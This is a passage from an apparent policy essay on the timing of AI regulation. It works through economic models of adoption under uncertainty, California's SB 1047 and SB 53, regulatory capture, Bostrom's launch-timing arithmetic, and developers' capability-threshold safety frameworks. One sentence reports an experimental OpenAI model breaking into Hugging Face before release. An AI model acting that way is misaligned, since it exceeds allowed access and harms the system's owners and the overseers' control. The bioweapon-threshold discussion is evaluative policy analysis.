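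The expected cost of waiting is 0.05 × 0.3 × 100 = 1.5. The temporary rule costs 1, so the government should act. If the probability of early harm were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the expected cost of waiting would be 0.5 and the government should wait.

Now suppose the rule is hard to repeal and costs a further 2 if it proves unneeded, which has a 95% chance of happening. Acting now then has an expected cost of 1 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.9, so waiting, at a cost of 1.5, is again the better choice.

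| Probability that a dangerous model does harm before the truth is known | Expected cost of waiting | Best choice if the rule is temporary (cost 1) | Best choice if the rule is hard to repeal (expected cost 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Wait | Wait |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | Act | Wait |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | Act | Act |

In the middle row, the government would gain from a sunset clause, which ends a rule automatically unless legislators renew it. With a reliable clause, it could act at a cost of 1 instead of waiting at a cost of 1.5, so the clause is worth 0.5. Disclosure is also valuable here, even if it prevents no harm directly. If it exposed dangers sooner and cut the probability of early harm from 0.3 to 0.1, it would reduce the cost of waiting by 1. If the hard-to-repeal rule were the only alternative to waiting, the government should accept disclosure at any cost below 1.

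People who agree on everything except the 5% chance of danger can reach opposite conclusions. Someone who puts the chance at 1% would calculate an expected loss from waiting of 0.3 and reject even the temporary rule. Someone who puts it at 20% would calculate an expected loss of 6 and accept even the rule that is hard to repeal. The probability of early harm must also include harm that occurs after a government learns the truth but before it can respond. Long lead times therefore increase the expected loss from waiting.

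The example assumes that the government will learn the truth after a year, whatever it does. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher likewise assumed that information about the consequences of development would come with time, even if nobody developed anything. For AI, this assumption is one of the main points in dispute.

### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

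*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may also lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have very harmful uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Society learns just by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

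An ideal planner switches a sector when the gain in output today exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster. Write *O* and *N* for what the sector can produce with the old and new technologies. If the two are equally suited to every sector, the condition is:

*N* − *O* > μλη × [*O*/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − 1)*N*/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the gain today. On the right, μ is the probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then occur, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the loss from being stuck with the new technology: the value of the old technology's lost output plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output, where δ is the damage per unit of that output. Dividing a growing yearly amount by the discount rate ρ minus its growth rate, *g*ₒ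 or *g*ₙ, gives its value today.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner adopts the new technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then in the rest as confidence in its safety rises. Their example assumes a 20% initial probability of disaster, an expected wait of twenty years if one is coming, and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If no disaster occurs, the probability falls to about 8% after twenty years and about 3% after forty.

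The most surprising result is that faster progress can slow adoption. The old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt it fully. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. The other is that when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay gives up only a small share of them. The planner discounts the future at 4% a year. If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, its output thirty years from now is worth about 94% as much to the planner as its output today, compared with about 66% if it grows by 2.6%. Even so, the least harmful sectors should start sooner in the fast case, because the new technology overtakes the old one earlier.

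Private firms would adopt the new technology too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the damage in each one. A simpler policy would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a set time and leave the others free to use it.

The result about growth depends on damage increasing with capability. In the *Online Appendix* to the later version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show that if damage stays constant, faster growth calls for faster adoption. They think increasing damage is the more natural assumption for many of the dangers people fear from AI. That seems right for cyberattacks, since a more capable model can break into better-defended systems. It is less obvious for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because a more capable model might make fewer mistakes.

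The forty and sixty years are illustrations, not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman say the figures that go into the model are hugely uncertain. The model also works only if the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate, set here at 4% a year, so it can't describe the explosive growth that some forecasters expect from recursive self-improvement. And it covers the use of AI across the economy rather than its development, so a planner who followed it might keep AI out of hospitals for decades while still letting developers train better models.

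### Learning from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Gans disputes the assumption that society learns about harms just by waiting. Gans instead assumes that harms come to light only when people use the technology, and that wider use makes them easier to detect. If so, delaying adoption also postpones the knowledge that was supposed to justify the delay.

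The model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses what share of the economy adopts AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this equals that share. In the second period, the planner chooses again. If adoption is reversible, the planner can abandon AI that has proved harmful; otherwise, everyone who adopted it in the first period must keep using it.

The table applies the model, without discounting, to an AI system that brings a benefit of 1 in each period but does damage of 5 if it turns out to be harmful. A planner with no prospect of learning whether the system is harmful should adopt it everywhere if the chance of harm is below 20%, and nowhere if it is above. The two right-hand columns describe a planner who puts that chance just below 20% and one who puts it just above. In the laboratory cases, research has a 50% chance of detecting a harmful system without anyone using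 it.

| How the planner learns | Is adoption reversible? | Best first-period adoption, 15% chance of harm | Best first-period adoption, 21% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Either | 100% | 0% |
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | About 71% | About 47% |
| In the laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

When people learn through use and can reverse their decision, even the pessimistic planner should adopt the system everywhere. At a 21% chance of harm, the expected loss in the first period is 0.05, but there is a 79% chance that the system proves safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, and the planner can abandon it otherwise. When people learn through use but adoption is irreversible, the optimist holds back somewhat in case the system is harmful, while the pessimist adopts some of it to find out. When people can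 learn just as much in a laboratory, the optimist should wait if adoption is irreversible. This last case is the closest to Acemoglu and Lensman's.

Which kind of learning is more realistic depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratories work well when test conditions resemble real use, as they often do for drugs and building materials, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. No laboratory could have shown what a new social media algorithm would do to a country's politics. Bengio and colleagues describe a poor match between AI tests and real use, which strengthens Gans's case.

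However, learning through use is a terrible way to discover catastrophic risks. If the first clear sign that a model can help someone make a pathogen is an epidemic, the government learns of the danger only through the harm it wanted to prevent. Gans sets such cases aside and concentrates on job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, which resemble the harms of earlier information technology. For those, the argument for using AI and correcting mistakes is strong, provided that someone is watching for mistakes and has the power to correct them.

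Gans also finds, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, that when people learn about a technology's harms by using it, making companies liable often works better than restricting them in advance. Liability costs little if the technology proves safe. But it deters a company only up to the amount the company could pay, and the damage from a large enough catastrophe would exceed the value of any developer.

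### Testing in two stages

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) quote this remark in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* but propose releasing systems to a few people first. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or test it on a limited group of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal harm, but it also exposes more people to it. Developers tend to be more optimistic about their systems than the rest of society, and the regulator can't see how optimistic each developer is.

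How much a small test can reveal is crucial. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the first users provide more information than later ones. Suppose a test on a million people would be certain to produce useful information. Under one version of their formula, the chance that a smaller test produces it is the square root of the share of that million tested, so a test on 10,000 people would have a 10% chance and a test on 250,000 would have a 50% chance.

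Economists usually propose to deal with harm to others through a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the damage it causes to give it a reason to avoid that damage. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this generally fails when developers and regulators disagree about the risk. A developer who is sure a system is safe expects to pay almost no tax on harm, and so releases it too widely. The regulator could raise the tax to compensate, but would need to know how overconfident the developer was.

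Under one proposal, the regulator first either permits a full release or requires a test on a limited group. After a test, it uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system widely or must withdraw it. In the proposal's model, this procedure produces the best outcome for society without the regulator having to find out what the developer believes.

Similar schemes already exist. More than fifty financial regulators let firms try new products on a limited number of customers, an approach Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced in 2015. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, meant to reveal risks before a wider release. When they first presented their paper, many people thought it implausible that a company would hold back a product for this reason.

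The procedure combines the strengths of the two earlier models, since people learn from real use while most of society remains unexposed. But it requires a regulator that can design a test and interpret the results. It is also bad at detecting harms that appear only at scale. A test with ten thousand users won't show how a chatbot affects a national labour market, and it may not include anyone who would use the chatbot to plan an attack.

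A limited release also doesn't protect against a system that does damage before its release. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July was experimental. For such systems, the first stage would have to begin inside the company, before the developer gave the model internet access.

### What can't be undone

Advocates of early action argue mainly that some harms are irreversible. Nobody can bring back people killed in an epidemic, and a developer can't recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone may have a copy. Governments may also lose the power to act, as Barnett argues about restraints on training. Advocates often treat the rules themselves as reversible, assuming that legislators will repeal any that prove unnecessary.

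People who want to wait argue that rules are hard to reverse. Agencies, compliance departments and companies that profit from a rule may defend it after its purpose has gone. Some of the losses from the delay a rule causes are also permanent, since a patient who dies before a useful drug arrives gains nothing if the rule is later repealed. People who hold this view often treat AI as reversible because they assume a developer can withdraw or repair a product that proves harmful.

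Both assumptions are true in some cases. A company can switch off a chatbot feature overnight, which favours learning from use, but it cannot recall published weights, which favours testing first. A legislature can end a reporting duty with little disruption, but it would have more trouble dismantling a licensing system once an industry had organised itself around it. Early action is therefore easiest to defend when the harm would be permanent and the rule would be easy to repeal, as with a temporary requirement to test a model before publishing its weights. The cases are hardest when both the harm and the rule would be permanent. Option value is then a reason both to act and to wait, so the decision depends on how likely the danger is and how soon it could occur.

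## The case that rules made now would be premature

A rule is premature only if a later one would do better even after counting the harm done in the meantime. By waiting a year, legislators could almost always learn more about AI and write a better rule. That alone doesn't make today's rule premature, because they could replace it later.

Three quantities decide the question. *H* is the expected harm that an early rule would prevent before a later one could take effect. *C* is what the early rule would cost over the same period, including any benefits it delayed. *L* is the lasting loss from having acted early, for example because the rule is hard to repeal or because passing it makes legislators less willing to pass a better one. The early rule is premature if:

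*H* < *C* + *L*

If legislators can easily replace a rule, *L* is close to zero. They should then pass it as long as it prevents more harm than it costs, even if everyone expects a much better rule in 2028.

People who call AI rules premature give four main reasons. A rule aimed at the wrong systems prevents little harm, which lowers *H*. A rule that outlives its purpose or entrenches the largest companies raises *L*. A rule that slows AI down raises *C*, because people wait longer for the benefits and the country may fall behind its rivals.

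### California's SB 1047

The California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

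Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm, and the bill would have prohibited release if the risk was "unreasonable". Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer able to train a covered model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, which is $10 million for a model at the $100 million threshold, and up to 30% for later violations.

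Many people in Silicon Valley fought SB 1047, as did OpenAI, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. That fairly describes much of the bill, but it would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would have had to judge which risks were unreasonable, and the attorney general could have sued those who judged badly.

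Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) still agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. His main objection was that the bill selected models by cost and computation, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. It would therefore have applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large model while leaving out smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. Newsom thought this could give the public a false sense of security.

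### Thresholds that go stale

Computation thresholds become outdated because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The lowest estimate that Barnett cites is that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train at the time of the veto would take roughly a tenth as many by December 2026, and the bill would not cover the new model.

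The same threshold can also cover too many models. As companies spend more on chips, ordinary commercial models may pass a level that only the most advanced models reached when legislators chose it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) cites a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much training computation as models did in 2023.

Legislators can reply that a threshold doesn't have to be fixed. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update its computation thresholds every year from 2027. But the agency couldn't have lowered the $100 million cost threshold, which the bill adjusted only for inflation. As training became cheaper, increasingly capable models would have fallen below it. The EU's approach is more flexible. Its default threshold is 10^25 operations, but regulators can also consider a model's capabilities and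 number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to dangerous models below the threshold.

A threshold that misses some dangerous models can still prevent harm by covering others. For now, the most capable models are generally among the most expensive to train, so the concern that a rule would target the wrong models is a better reason to make thresholds easy to change than to have no rule.

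### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The bill relies mainly on disclosure, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "much narrower than its predecessor".

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
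| Safety policy | Write, publish and follow one | Kept for large developers |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Release despite an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Prohibition dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected employees and contractors | Protects employees who work on safety risks |
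| Customer checks by computing clusters | Required | Dropped |
| Updates to the threshold | An agency changes it by regulation | A department recommends changes to the legislature |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million |

SB 53 did little to meet Newsom's stated objection. It kept the same computation threshold, gave officials less power to update it, and exempted smaller developers from the main duties. The large change was a lighter burden on companies, which means a much lower *C* in the formula. Publishing a safety policy costs a company far less than proving to an auditor that a release is reasonably safe, so a disclosure rule can be worth having even if it misses part of its target.

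No model is known to have caused harm in 2025 on the scale that SB 1047 described, so the year's delay did no visible damage. This is weak evidence that waiting was safe, because a small risk of catastrophe usually produces no catastrophe in any one year. Waiting also didn't produce a better-informed version of the first bill. An early draft of SB 53 required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns. Someone who thought audits essential could reasonably say that California waited a year and got a weaker law.

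Newsom also had a political reason to act by then. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the law came after Congress failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom, in his signing statement, justified California's role partly by the lack of a comprehensive federal framework.

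### Rules that outlive their reasons

Environmental review is the usual American example of a rule that became an unintended burden. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 2020 the White House Council on Environmental Quality reported that agencies took 4.5 years on average to complete a full impact statement. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, found that opponents had sued over nearly two-thirds of the solar projects in their sample, so a law meant to protect the environment was delaying clean power. Congress set a two-year limit for the statements in 2023, more than half a century after passing the law.

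Nuclear licensing is a less clear example. Many people blame safety rules for the soaring cost of American reactors, and rules did make them more expensive, but so did poor management and low productivity. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) attributes over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. The cost of the building that encloses the reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations explained only part of that increase.

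These studies measure the burdens of rules, but a full comparison would also count the pollution and accidents the rules prevented. The delays are also concentrated in a small share of projects, since the council itself estimates that fewer than 1% of environmental reviews require a full statement. Both examples require approval before a project can start, and environmental review also gives opponents a chance to sue. These features would also make an AI licensing system hard to remove, whereas a duty to publish a safety policy involves neither prior approval nor that chance to sue.

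AI rules have so far been easier to change than these older laws. Biden's executive order lasted less than fifteen months, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems before they took effect. But new rules have fewer defenders than old ones, so AI rules may become harder to change as compliance departments and auditing firms grow.

### Rules that favour incumbents

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that bind them to their advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then at the White House, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was to blame for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. On this view, a large developer supports safety rules because it can afford to comply with them and its future competitors can't.

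Vice President JD Vance makes a similar argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In a February 2025 speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he says that restricting AI development now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". He cites the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which he says left small firms with endless legal costs and led some to block European users.

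Compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small firms. If a reporting duty costs every developer $2 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue spends 0.4% of it on compliance, and one with $10 million spends 20%. Evidence also supports Vance's example. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology companies that serve more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for EU residents, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%. The overall effect faded by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising.

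Legislators can spare small firms the heaviest duties, as California did, but this worsens the problem Newsom raised, because a small company might train a dangerous model. A rule that covers every dangerous system will therefore burden some start-ups.

Large AI companies have not all lobbied for rules. OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it and other industry groups wanted it amended. A company might still support a weak rule to prevent a stronger one, so Anthropic's support doesn't disprove Sacks's charge. But companies can also capture policy by weakening or blocking rules, so concerns about capture should extend to the changes made to SB 53 in the legislature. Its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the bill dropped whistleblower protection for contractors.

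### The White House from Paris to the abandoned order

Vance opened the Paris speech by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and said the administration would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. The free-market think tank R Street, in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, welcomed the speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be able to try new technologies without prior approval.

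In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump issued an order against those laws, which set up the litigation task force and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding. In it he complained that fifty sets of rules would be especially hard on start-ups. That objection would apply at any date, and a single federal law passed now would resolve it, so it does not show that regulation is premature.

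By May 2026 the White House had prepared its own order. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) describes a voluntary framework under which companies would share new models with the government before release. Officials worried that powerful systems such as Anthropic's Mythos, then unreleased, could threaten national security and the economy through cyberattacks. According to Semafor, OpenAI supported the order, which would not have created a licensing regime.

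On 21 May, Trump indefinitely postponed signing the order while executives he had invited were on their way to the ceremony, Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied against the order. Trump said that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", and the White House was concerned that the order could reduce the American lead over China. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

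The reversal didn't last long. In June Trump signed the order on classified benchmarks and pre-release review, again without licensing, and the voluntary accord followed in September. The administration still disliked precautionary rules, but it accepted some early scrutiny once officials saw a specific danger from a specific model. The dispute in May also divided the largest companies, with OpenAI on one side and the heads of Meta and xAI on the other, a split that neither Sacks's account nor its opposite would predict.

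### What delay would cost

The concern about China is strongest when the two countries are closely matched and a rule slows only one of them. It applies much more to a limit on training than to a review before release, because a company can keep training its next model while officials test the current one. A voluntary framework would also have let companies decline a review they thought would delay them too much.

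The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that delaying superintelligence can lead to deaths even without a rival. He compares the decision to build it to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human goals might cure most of what kills them.

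Bostrom's simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching immediately increases life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If successful superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%.

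A second model allows for waiting while researchers make the system safer. Each year of waiting exposes people to ordinary causes of death but makes the eventual launch less dangerous. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the planner should launch once the chance of extinction is below about 19%. The table shows the waiting times calculated from the formula.

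| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Slow progress can favour an immediate launch because waiting achieves little. In Bostrom's later models, valuing future years less than present ones usually lengthens the wait, as does aversion to risk, while a better quality of life after the launch shortens it. Giving extra weight to the worst off also tends to shorten the wait, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose.

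All of these models count only benefits to people who already exist. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later, and many living people care about that. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter expected people to quote the surgery comparison as a general case for speed, without its assumptions. Bostrom replied that he would not "all-things-considered endorse" the moral view that counts only existing people, but that it might deserve a place in a "moral parliament", where several ethical theories share influence over a decision. This is a reasonable defence of studying the view, but not of basing policy on it alone.

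The objection also comes from people worried about their own lives. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of living to 65. He calls accelerating AI under present conditions "abhorrent". Even on Bostrom's moral view, someone who thinks the risk is high and expects safety research to be useful should want to wait for years.

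Bostrom expects safety research to progress especially fast once developers have a finished system to study, so a six-month pause at that stage could reduce the risk more than the same pause today. A pause that came too early might also seem pointless and leave people less willing to pause again. Pausing could also drive the work to less scrupulous developers, and a short pause could become a permanent ban. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", although he says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

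Even if a pause is best left until later, governments need to prepare for it early. Bostrom notes that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A government with no evaluators and no power to stop a release couldn't impose a pause when it would be most useful. An argument against pausing now can therefore also be a reason to start hiring evaluators and passing laws.

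### Which rules these arguments tell against

The four arguments apply most strongly to pauses and licences. Both can be expensive and hard to end, and a licence may also favour companies with large legal departments. The arguments for and against mandatory testing before release are more evenly balanced. Testing requires a workable definition of which models to test, and its cost depends on how long the tests take, but officials could start with a short review and a sunset clause.

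The arguments have little force against hiring evaluators, collecting incident reports or protecting whistleblowers. These measures cost little, are easy to adapt, and don't give large developers much advantage over small ones. Anyone who opposes even these as premature has to claim that *H* is almost zero. The source who told Axios that the May order was "unnecessary" seems to have meant something like this. Newsom rejected that claim about the size of the danger in his message vetoing SB 1047.

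A critic could still oppose light rules because they might lead to heavier ones, such as a licensing requirement, but the record so far is too mixed to justify rejecting a reporting duty on that ground. SB 53 requires yearly recommendations on whether to redefine which developers it covers, and New York's later law is somewhat stricter. But California moved from a demanding bill to a modest one, and the EU postponed some of its heaviest duties.

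## Rules that take effect when a capability threshold is crossed

A legislature or a company can write a strict rule today that has no effect until AI reaches a stated capability. People can support such a rule without agreeing on when powerful AI will arrive. An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that a stated safeguard applies once someone finds a stated capability in a model. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on this idea with METR in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

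A rule of this kind has four parts: a capability, a test for it, a safeguard, and a consequence if the safeguard is missing. In Karnofsky's main example, the capability is advising a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance, perhaps above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Evaluators test whether a model is close to this ability. If a model has it, the developer must make sure that even determined users can't get such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them. A developer that can't do both may not release or keep the model. In practice, it would probably have to pause development once tests suggested that the capability was near.

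Karnofsky thinks such a rule could appeal to both sides of the timing dispute. People who expect the capability next year would expect the rule to require strong safeguards then, while those who expect it in 2050, or never, would expect the rule to require little beyond testing. The rule offers less to people who want governments to deal first with present harms. Karnofsky accepts that if-then commitments suit a few large catastrophes better than damage that builds up over many small incidents.

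Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. For a framework to work as Karnofsky intended, several things have to be true:

- The test detects the capability before anyone can use it to do harm.
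- The safeguard is ready by then.
- The threshold stays where the developer set it, unless there is a good reason to move it.
- Someone can make the developer comply.

### Detecting the capability in time

The ideal test for Karnofsky's example would be to ask people without expertise to make a weapon, give half of them the model, and compare the results. Nobody can run this experiment safely, so evaluators use substitutes. The best is a laboratory trial with a harmless organism that presents similar difficulties, but this is slow and expensive. The most common is a set of biology questions. Answering them is much easier than making a weapon, so a model that does badly even after testers have tried hard to get good answers is probably not dangerous, but one that does well may or may not be.

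Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests. In explaining its February revision, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low but can't show that it is high.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

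In May 2025, Anthropic added the safeguards for the lower threshold to Claude Opus 4. It treats newer models the same way, including Claude Opus 5.5, according to that model's September 2026 system card. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would provide warning of a sudden jump in ability.

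A randomised trial published in February 2026 seems to suggest that the lower threshold is further away. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues studied 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

The trial's result doesn't contradict Anthropic's decision about Opus 5.5. The trial tested older models with novices, while Anthropic was deciding about a newer model and people who might have a science degree. The standards of proof also differed. Hong and colleagues looked for a measurable benefit and didn't find one, though a trial of this size could miss a modest one, whereas Anthropic adds safeguards when it can't exclude a large benefit. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent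 laboratory workers, but weak evidence about Opus 5.5. Anthropic's decision is not evidence that Opus 5.5 could help anyone make a weapon. A trial of Opus 5.5 with science graduates that ruled out any sizeable benefit would contradict Anthropic's classification.

Such a trial might come too late. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial and found the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time it finished. The most informative tests are also the slowest, so the threshold has to include a margin. Suppose a developer tests its models every six months, a laboratory trial takes eight months and the safeguard takes a year to build. A model might reach the warning level just after a round of tests, so that level would have to come 26 months before the danger.

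Karnofsky recommends a buffer of this kind, but nobody knows how to measure one. Anthropic's first policy specified a sixfold buffer between tested models and the threshold. The company dropped that figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support it. It also lengthened the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left staff too little time to improve the tests.

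### Having the safeguard ready

The safeguards for Anthropic's lower biology threshold are the best evidence that if-then commitments can work. They include classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers) and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had them ready when it needed them, at a cost it considers reasonable, and says its policy led staff to treat them as a condition of launching a model. Some other companies have since added similar classifiers.

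Stronger safeguards may not be ready when a model crosses the threshold that requires them. The most demanding level in RAND's guidelines on protecting model weights is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND says reaching that level is "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies. If a model needed that protection next year, a developer that had promised to provide it would have to stop or break its promise.

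Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model reached the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more uses and advise governments on how to detect the threat. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers couldn't misuse or steal the model, which would probably require RAND's second-highest security level. Anthropic could therefore meet all its commitments for this threshold without doing everything it believes is needed.

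### Keeping the threshold in place

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have revised their frameworks since 2023, and both have made some promises depend on their rivals.

| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | First version: training pauses if safeguards fall behind, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | First version: no release of models above "medium" risk and no further development above "high", after counting safeguards |
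| October 2024 | Anthropic | Replaces fixed tests with a general case that models are far from a threshold; may lower safeguards if a rival is about to pass one without equivalent protection |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security for the lower biology threshold no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
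| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the pause promise and separates its own plans from industry recommendations |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Decides that constant or slowing progress can't meet its threshold for automated AI research, however much AI contributes |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Introduces safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, and reviews before staff use and before release |

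Under the conditions OpenAI attached to its 2025 exception, it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

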